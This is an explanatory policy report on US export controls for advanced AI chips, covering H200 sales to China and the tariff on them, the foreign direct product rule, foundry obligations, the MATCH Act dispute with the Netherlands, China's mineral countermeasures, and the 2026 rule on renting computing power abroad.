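- H200s that go to China from a third country, or that change hands inside China;
- H200s for the foreign sites of Chinese companies;
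- applications without the required certifications.

As a result, Alibaba could receive case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but would face a presumption of denial for the same chips at its own site in Europe. A third-country supplier shipping H200s straight to China would face the same presumption, because case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. Limiting case-by-case review to US exports also helps the government collect its money.

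### The 25 percent charge

Trump first asked for a share of chip sales to China in August 2025, when he said the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from Nvidia's H20. The legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and ECRA bars fees for export license applications. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a federal harbor charge on exported cargo because the government calculated it from the cargo's value, not from the services the shipper used. The H20 charge has the same weakness because it is a percentage of sales revenue.

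For the H200, the administration raised the share to 25 percent and turned it into an import tariff. Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on January 14, 2026, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and to qualify for case-by-case review, the chip must go to the United States for testing before it is shipped to China. The importer owes the tariff when the chip arrives in the United States. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), in The Computer & Internet Lawyer, also links the tariff and the review policy in this way. Both took effect on the same day.

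The 25 percent charge is a tariff on a chip's declared value at import, which can differ from the final price, though news reports often describe it as a cut of Nvidia's sales. If a chip were declared at $20,000 and the Chinese customer paid $30,000, the U.S. government would collect $5,000 from the tariff, compared with $7,500 from a 25 percent share of revenue.

The constitutional objection to the tariff remains. The government can argue that the duty is due when a chip enters the country, whatever happens to it afterward. But according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the tariff doesn't apply to chips for the US technology supply chain. An H200 can therefore be exempt if it stays in an American data center, but not if it is headed for Shanghai. A court might well see that as a tax on exports, but it may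 never hear the case, because the companies best placed to sue depend on the government for their licenses.

The charge also faces a policy objection. A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a sale that endangers national security any safer, and the security justification for the charge is weak when a sale poses no such danger. Unlike a corrective tax, which would vary with the harm, the charge is the same whether the buyer is a retailer or a surveillance company. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

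The arrangement may have discouraged buyers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese officials worried the chips could have hidden vulnerabilities because they pass through American territory on the way to China.

### What China bought in 2026

The US government approved far more chips than China received. The records that Mast released include approvals for about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to ship between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. If the approved chips were all H200s and MI325Xs, they amounted to at least 879,000 H100 equivalents, because an H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100 and an MI325X is faster.

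Nvidia had approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* shows from the same records that AMD could sell a similar number to subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Selling to them doesn't necessarily break the January rule, because the export regulations have their own definition of a "military end user". But the approvals are hard to reconcile with the idea that the customer checks keep the chips away from the Chinese military.

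Sales also depended on the Chinese government. In December 2025 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they needed and for what. The officials were considering import limits based on how many Chinese chips a company bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In January China reportedly agreed to let in several hundred thousand H200s. In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had orders from China and was restarting H200 production (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). By May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but they had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, and Nvidia had not delivered any.

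Deliveries had begun by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "very few" so far, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. In August Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centers as near zero. In the quarter that ended on October 25, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still cited the outdated August statement in December.

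On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these products to China and did not expect to sell any there in the next quarter. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's restrictions are a likely reason. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, although several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. But the announcement also came a week after Huang resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese agent, when Nvidia was under heavy political pressure in the US.

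The $2.4 billion can't include most of the chips in Hong Kong. Divided among 600,000 chips, it would be $4,000 each, and an H200 costs several times that. Nvidia probably hadn't yet recorded most of these chips as sales. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS considers the chips to have already reached their destination.

The $2.4 billion in sales made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter, whereas China had once accounted for at least a fifth. A 25 percent tariff on those chips would bring the US government about $600 million if their declared value equaled the sale price.

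### Should the United States sell?

Trump argued that the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips (Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*). A Chinese developer who buys H200s keeps writing software for CUDA and gives Huawei neither revenue nor experience, and Nvidia can spend its Chinese income on research. On this view, the safest policy is to sell chips good enough to keep Chinese customers but a generation or two behind the best American ones. The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls Huawei's prospects in a home market without Nvidia the strongest argument against tighter limits.

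Opponents think the sales give China what it lacks most, computing power. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Moolenaar (2025) warned of "potentially millions of chips" that were generations beyond what China could make. He argued that total computing power, not the efficiency of a single chip, drives progress in AI, so a large number of slightly older chips could still erase much of the American lead. Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, argued that the sales would conflict with ECRA's policy on exports that add to another country's military potential, citing the Justice Department's recent description of H200s as "integral to modern military applications" (Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*).

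Much of this dispute depends on whether an American chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to the supply. Suppose Chinese factories can make a million AI chips a year. If Chinese companies want only a million, then importing 500,000 H200s takes business from Huawei. If they want three million, Huawei sells everything it can make anyway, and the H200s add to China's computing power.

The 2026 figures are more consistent with a shortage. Exporters applied to send 3.4 million chips to China in about six months. Huawei shipped 572,000 there in the first half of the year, according to a Townhall article opposing new restrictions. The applications may overstate demand, since companies that expect partial approval have a reason to request more than they need. But even much lower demand would exceed what Huawei supplied. In the short run, H200 sales would probably have increased China's total computing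 power without taking many sales from Huawei.

The case for selling is stronger over the long term, because the software and suppliers companies choose today affect which chips they buy in five years. But selling can only make Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia if Beijing lets them buy, and in 2026 it largely didn't. Huawei was sheltered from competition partly because Beijing held back H200s that Washington had already licensed. Beijing's refusal also weakens the case against selling in practice, because most of the military risk opponents feared requires chips that Chinese companies never received. That could change quickly if Beijing released the chips held in Hong Kong.

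### American buyers first

Apart from military concerns, critics object that if chips are scarce, selling them to Chinese companies such as Alibaba leaves fewer for American companies. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Warren wrote the GAIN AI Act to give American customers priority, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defense bill.

According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, a chipmaker applying for an export license would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that the export would not create one. It would also have had to certify that foreign customers were not getting better prices or terms, and that they would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the customers' home market.

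The last condition would have been very hard to verify, because a Chinese company can train a model at home and offer it worldwide over the internet. The others would have been easier to verify, since they concern the seller's own orders and prices. Supporters expected the bill to help startups in particular, which have less influence with Nvidia than the largest cloud companies. Opponents replied that the risk of a domestic shortage was exaggerated and that more restrictions would drive foreign customers to rival suppliers. The shortage argument is probably weakest for the H200. American companies may not want many more H200s because the chip is now two generations behind Nvidia's best, although making them can still use capacity that newer chips need.

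Negotiators dropped the bill in December 2025 after lobbying by Nvidia, which had White House support. The January 2026 rule adopted part of the idea by forbidding exports that would delay American orders. But BIS can amend that rule at any time, and the rule includes no right of first refusal or condition on prices.

Nvidia has since softened its position. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat a bill with that purpose. Huang said he did not know the bill's details and did not recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States, although he had done so when speaking to reporters a year earlier (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

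## How do the controls reach factories and machines abroad?

Nvidia is an American company, so US law covers its exports. But most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch, Japanese and American machines. US controls reach those factories mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign-made goods. The first Trump administration applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, and BIS has since written versions for advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines.

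### From Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose a Taiwanese company designs a data center processor with a TPP of 6,000. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and the designer sells it to a company in Malaysia. The chip has no American parts and never enters the United States.

Whether US law applies depends first on how TSMC made the chip. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* defines a "direct product" as the immediate result of using a technology or software. The rule also covers the output of a factory if equipment essential to production is itself a direct product of US technology. TSMC's factories use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most chip designers use American software, so almost any advanced chip meets this first condition.

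A great many ordinary chips would too, so the Bureau of Industry and Security limits each version of the rule to particular combinations of goods, destinations, buyers and uses, as its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The version for advanced chips covers only products that meet the performance thresholds, which this processor does.

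In 2022 this version applied to chips bound for China. In 2023 BIS extended it to more countries, and to any country if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule now covers advanced chips going anywhere, and the November 2026 rule kept that scope while rescinding the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide system.

The processor is therefore subject to US regulations, but whether it needs a license depends on the same checks an exporter in California would make. The table covers cases where BIS trusts the designer and the buyer won't rent the chips to Chinese companies.

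| Buyer of the Taiwanese-made processor | US license |
|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan | Not required |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Required since November 19, 2026 |
| US company's data center in Malaysia | Not required if the exporter reports the sale |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Required, with a presumption of denial |

Exporters were not always sure whether sales to Chinese companies' units abroad needed a license. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that these sales had needed one since 2023, Tolomia (2026) reported.

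American agents can't simply search a factory in Taiwan, so the rule works mainly because foreign companies need American machines, parts and software. A foundry that ignored the rule could be put on the Entity List and lose access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter license requirements.

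### What foundries and packagers must check

A foundry may not know how fast a customer's chip will be. Its contract may forbid it to examine the design file, and the file may not be enough to determine the speed anyway. A customer can also order a modest chip and have a packaging company combine several into a powerful one. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the control thresholds. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip matching one Sophgo had ordered turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

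In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packagers must now presume that a logic chip is a controlled data center chip if its maker used a "16/14 nanometer" process or a more advanced one. A foundry always knows which process it used, whatever the customer claims. The 2025 rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved designer vouches for the chip. BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek.
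- An authorized designer does so. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The foundry collects information about it and reports to BIS every quarter.
- The foundry or an approved packager confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS initially approved 24 packagers.

The form for vetting authorized designers includes simple warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. Authorization is meant to be temporary. After December 31, 2026, designers keep it only if they have applied for approval, and then for only 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended that deadline from April 13, 2026.

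Chinese designers can't be approved or authorized, so they relied on the transistor count. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that they could get some advanced processors from TSMC and Samsung without a US license by using independent packagers. The November 2026 rule closed this route to designers that are located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or have a parent company there, unless they are approved or authorized.

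TSMC and Samsung then suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including smartphone chips, while they applied for licenses. The Financial Times expected BIS to approve the consumer chips, but with delays. TSMC has also held shipments to designers outside China, according to a Nikkei Asia report that the company hasn't confirmed. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the 16- and 14-nanometer processes are about ten years old and that manufacturers use them for chips in televisions and cars. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) describes fears in South Korea that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers will lose business. The new rule makes it harder to pass off an AI chip as a phone chip, but BIS must now review many phone chips to find a few disguised AI chips.

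Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight, because Israel is in neither of the country groups whose companies can be authorized. Without approval, a designer's foundry needs a license to ship the chips, even to a customer in a friendly country. BIS chose the eligible groups partly because their members belong to multilateral export control regimes. Israel follows the lists of the main one, the Wassenaar Arrangement, but isn't a member. The Israeli design teams of Nvidia and Intel should be less affected because both parent companies are on the approved list.

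### Machines and memory

A country that can't buy advanced chips may try to make them, so the United States also controls chipmaking machines. The controls target factories that make "advanced-node" chips. These include processors made with a 16/14-nanometer process or better, or with three-dimensional transistors, and flash memory for storage with 128 layers or more, according to Holland & Knight (2024). The October 2022 rules also restricted Americans, including those working for foreign companies, from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* notes that BIS added more machines to its list a year later, apparently to match new Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

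In December 2024 BIS wrote two versions of the foreign direct product rule for machines. One covers a short list of important tools going anywhere in China. The other covers almost all other chipmaking tools, but only if they are going to specially marked companies on the Entity List, initially 16. Both can apply to a foreign machine because it contains a single American chip. BIS tells exporters to presume that every machine contains one, so according to Mondaq the rules reach virtually all chipmaking equipment in the world. But BIS exempted shipments from a group of countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan, leaving those two governments to control their own companies' sales.

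The same package added controls on high-bandwidth memory. They apply to any memory stack whose memory bandwidth density, its bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. For example, a stack that moves 800 gigabytes a second and covers 110 square millimeters has a density of about 7.3. Every type in production when BIS wrote the rule was over the limit. SK hynix and Samsung make this memory with American tools, so they need a US license to send it from South Korea to China. Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the processor's thresholds instead.

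### Dutch and Japanese licenses

Since 2019, the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. According to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary against new legislation, one such machine had too little American content for the United States to block its sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and the export license lapsed. In 2023 the Dutch government extended its controls to ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. In September 2024 it also took over from the United States the licensing of two older DUV models.

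Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its rules don't name China, but they set simpler procedures for exports to a list of friendly countries that doesn't include China. The Japanese and Dutch governments decide each application under their own law and can approve a sale that BIS would refuse an American company.

When the US bans sales of a chipmaking machine and its allies don't, the effect depends on the machine. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and a factory needs working equipment for all of them. If only American companies make a certain tool, a US ban can stop production. If Japan's Tokyo Electron sells a good substitute, a Chinese factory buys it instead, and the American company loses a customer without any benefit to US security.

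The largest remaining gap is in maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even when they could no longer sell the same machine there. China has bought many machines that need servicing. Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

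### What the MATCH Act would compel

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the more capable kind, to anyone in China. It also names five Chinese companies: Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. All their factories and affiliates would face a presumption of denial for equipment, parts and technical support, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Currently, Commerce officials have to assess each affiliate separately and can choose to approve a license.

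The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies a deadline to adopt equivalent controls. The Senate version sets it at 150 days, which a single waiver could extend by up to 90. The House version allows 240 days. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to that country's machines through the foreign direct product rule. Under the Senate text, officials would first have to certify that the ally had not aligned, that diplomacy was exhausted and that delay was causing material harm. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute might therefore withhold certification.

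The MATCH Act is due to go into the same defense bill as the AI Overwatch Act. Congress had not passed the bill by December 4, 2026. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act's ban on servicing. Eastland reports that companies such as ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines, but could still apply for it.

### Allied objections and the American reply

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill went "way too far". If it becomes law, his government will ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The Dutch government had already called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Ten Dutch lawmakers want the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's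 extraterritorial provisions, according to *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua. The Commission has since joined the Dutch in opposing the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

Part of the objection is commercial. ASML earned 19 percent of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026, and Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron earned an even larger share there. That money helps pay for the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese rivals. Hindustan Times also points out that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which are common in cars and consumer electronics. China couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. A ban on servicing could even help a Chinese toolmaker, which might hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them.

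The bill's sponsors reply that the current rules are too easy to evade. The bill covers whole companies because a Chinese company can buy machines for an older factory and later move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Moolenaar argues that the bill would "create a level playing field for US and allied toolmakers" (Asianet Newsable's *US Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Close China Semiconductor Loopholes*). This is a fair complaint on behalf of American companies that have already lost the business, but it doesn't answer the Dutch argument about sovereignty. A government can agree that a gap exists and still want to decide for itself whether to close it.

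Some American opponents think the bill would weaken the president's bargaining position with allies. ECRA directs the president to seek allied controls "to the extent possible", and amuse on X argues that a fixed standard and deadline would leave him less to bargain with. The Dutch decisions of 2019 and 2024 suggest that negotiation can work. But four years of negotiation since the first broad controls have not closed the servicing gap, which supports the sponsors' case.

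### China's countermeasures

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of certain minerals. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and most of the germanium, used in fiber optics and infrared lenses. It also refines about 90 percent of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In November 2025, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the two governments suspended some of their restrictions for a year.

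| Chinese measure | Recent US action | Effect of the 2025 truce |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium, August 2023 | Chip controls of October 2022 | Stayed in force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US, December 3, 2024 | Equipment and memory controls a day earlier | Suspended until November 27, 2026 |
| Licenses for seven rare earths, April 2025 | New tariffs | Stayed in force |
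| Licenses for more rare earths and for foreign goods containing them, October 2025 | Extension of Entity List rules to affiliates | Suspended until November 10, 2026 |

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026 unless China renewed them. Beijing can still use the underlying license requirements to slow shipments without announcing a new ban.

China's retaliatory measure of October 2025 resembled the foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese license to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. American officials called this an attempt to control the world's supply chains, and Dutch officials now describe the MATCH Act in similar terms. China suspended the measure, and in return the United States paused its own new rule, which had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned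 by listed ones.

Rules on chatbots and driverless cars rarely provoke this kind of response. They usually apply to every company that serves the local market, foreign or domestic, and a foreign company that complies can keep selling. California's time limits for children don't stop China from developing chatbots, and barring Waymo from freeways doesn't harm any foreign government. Chip controls single out certain countries and are meant to hold back their military capability, so a Chinese buyer often can't qualify by changing its behavior.

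Governments sometimes threaten retaliation over technology rules they think target their companies. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought discriminated against American technology companies.

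## Can access to rented computing power be controlled?

Until November 2026, the chip controls applied mainly when hardware moved or changed owners. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could still rent them in Malaysia. It would send its training data to a data center there over the internet, run the job and download the finished model. The chips never left Malaysia, and the data center's owner had bought them lawfully.

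BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that the export regulations don't cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. But an AI developer mainly wants the calculations, which are the same on a rented chip as on one it owns.

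The October 2023 rules required a license for chips going anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. They did not specify whether this covered a Malaysian company that bought chips to rent them to Alibaba. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Smuggling to China probably accounts for some of those imports, but data center operators who could serve Chinese customers openly had less reason to smuggle.

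Renting chips to a Chinese customer is less risky than selling them in one respect, because the owner keeps the chips and can cut off the customer's access. But ending the lease doesn't take back a trained model that the customer has already downloaded. A government that wants to prevent the training therefore has to act before it is finished.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to limit how many chips each country could accumulate, regardless of who rented them. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world but relaxed it for some countries and buyers. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could have bought chips with few restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including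 Malaysia and Singapore, would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models.

Smaller orders did not count toward the cap. A customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a license. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice to BIS, according to JD Supra.

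BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also set up authorizations that let trusted data center companies build abroad without a license for each shipment. A company from an allied country could keep no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. It also had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Companies from other countries could apply for a separate authorization, one country at a time.

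These caps would have narrowed the rental gap without requiring anyone to identify the final user. But they would also have restricted harmless projects, since chips used by a Malaysian bank would have counted toward the same national limit as chips used by a Chinese AI company. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the rule imposed country quotas on mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the customer's cluster. Allies also protested. Poland and Portugal had caps while Germany and France did not, although all four belong to the European Union's single market.

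Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime Malaysia had neither a cap on its chips nor a clear rule about who could rent them.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, applies by customer instead of by the country's total. A seller now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews applications case by case, says computing power on this scale can train and run models that support weapons development,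 cyber-espionage and disinformation.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. National Law Review calculates that with Nvidia's newer B200 it takes only 334 chips, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

The threshold can also be converted into training time. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so dividing 12 million by 16 gives the cluster's peak speed with the 16-bit numbers common in training: 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. If the cluster achieves 40 percent of its peak, a reasonable assumption for a well-run job, it performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations then takes

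10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 386 days.

The run would take about 17 months at 30 percent utilization and about 10 months at 50 percent. Using 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years at the original 40 percent utilization. A Chinese developer that stayed under the threshold at one data center therefore could not train a very large model from scratch quickly enough for it to be useful. It could still adapt existing models, run experiments and serve a good number of customers.

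WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" because the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much each year without a license. But the two figures measure different things, since the old allowance limited shipments to any customer in a year, while the new threshold counts only the computing power available to companies from restricted countries.

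Lawyers describe the count differently. WilmerHale adds up what all such companies receive, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) applies the limit to each company. If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rented 100 H100s from the same data center, together they would exceed 12 million TPP, but each alone would be far below that. BIS could resolve this after the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

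An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share work as one pool, even if the only connection is digital. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. If it connected them for a single training run, the sites might count as linked, but the operators might not know about each other. Answering users' questions (inference) doesn't require such a connection, so the control is probably weaker for inference than for training.

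The control does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. The same Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the control.

### Finding out who the customer is

As with chip sales, the test includes where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. The data center must also check for direct or indirect ownership and control. BIS included this requirement to catch companies that restructure or spin off a business to escape the rule.

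The control can apply when the customer has no Chinese owner. According to Holland & Knight, it covers a customer that trains models for a company from a restricted country, helps to train them or provides models to that company. A Singaporean startup with only local shareholders could therefore be covered if it rented 1,000 H100s to build a model for Tencent. The data center would need to know the startup's clients as well as its owners.

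Chip sellers depend on the data centers for this information. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a seller must obtain details of the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough detail, BIS presumes that the seller knew, so a seller can't protect itself by staying uninformed. The seller must then resolve the problem or get a license before shipping.

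The presumption works best against an operator that keeps poor records or refuses to share them, and less well against a customer with convincing false documents. A shell company with a nominee director in Singapore may pass an honest data center's checks, and neither the data center nor the chip seller has an intelligence agency's means of finding the real owner.

Katten advises data centers to ask customers what they will use the chips for, prohibit resale to restricted companies, and keep the right to audit or suspend customers. These contract terms would help data centers act on suspicious use, but could require customers to reveal commercially sensitive work.

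### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese-owned customer

Suppose a Malaysian company is building a data center in Johor with 4,000 H200s. A software company registered in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, China, wants to rent 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which is over the threshold.

The server seller needs a license for two reasons. First, advanced AI chips have required one for Malaysia since November 19, 2026, as they have for Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten notes that in reviewing applications for these five countries, BIS will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with the United States. Second, the seller must ask the Malaysian company about its customers, and the data center control requires a license if the company discloses the Hangzhou parent. The seller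 also needs a license if the company refuses to answer, because BIS then presumes that the seller knows about the parent.

The requirements depend on how many chips the Chinese-owned company rents, where the data center is and who owns it. The table assumes the data center has 4,000 H200s and no other customers from restricted countries.

| Data center | H200s rented to the Chinese-owned company | License because of the country | License because of the customer |
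|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, one site in Malaysia | 700 | Required | Not required |
| Malaysian company, one site in Malaysia | 1,000 | Required | Required |
| Malaysian company, two linked sites in Malaysia | 500 at each | Required | Required |
| US company in Malaysia | 1,000 | Not required if the seller reports the sale | Required |
| Japanese company in Japan | 1,000 | Not required | Required |
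| Any company in Virginia | 1,000 | Not required | Not required |

The exception for US companies covers only the country requirement, and sellers that use it must report to BIS every month. An American cloud company can get chips for Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, but both need the same license to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

The United Arab Emirates has better terms than the five countries. Most shipments there require a license, but BIS presumes it will approve the application. A preapproved recipient needs no license if all the end users are preapproved too, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). These terms preserve favorable treatment that BIS gave the country in July 2026. They don't override the data center control, so an Emirati company would still need a license to rent 1,000 H200s to the company in the example.

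### Duties after delivery

Suppose the Chinese-owned company rents only 500 H200s when the Johor data center opens, and asks for another 500 a year later. The expansion requires a license even though nobody ships anything. The export regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and BIS treats crossing 12 million TPP as such a change. The Malaysian company would be responsible even if it had acquired the chips secondhand and had no part in importing them.

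If a seller ships chips without a license, it must tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's authorization. The rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server, even if American parts make up only a small share of the server's value.

Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold to restricted companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat would worry a company that needs new chips every year, but an operator that has finished buying might accept it. Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to a data center that applies in time but gets no answer within the 90 days. BIS also has not said what factors will decide the case-by-case reviews.

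Recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show a user, are excluded. The exclusion covers only systems designed and used solely to rank, filter or suggest content. A company relying on the exclusion must file a report with BIS. The exclusion could help online retailers and social media companies such as TikTok. BIS considers these systems a smaller threat than models that could support military work.

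The same chips can run either kind of software. If TikTok's parent, ByteDance, used a cluster for recommendations during the day and trained a chatbot on it at night, it would lose the exclusion, but an outsider couldn't see the change by looking at the building. Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. The operative text excludes recommender systems, but the introduction seems to let existing operators serve them without a license for only 90 days. The firm recommends that companies confirm the exclusion is available before relying on it.

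### How governments and companies reacted

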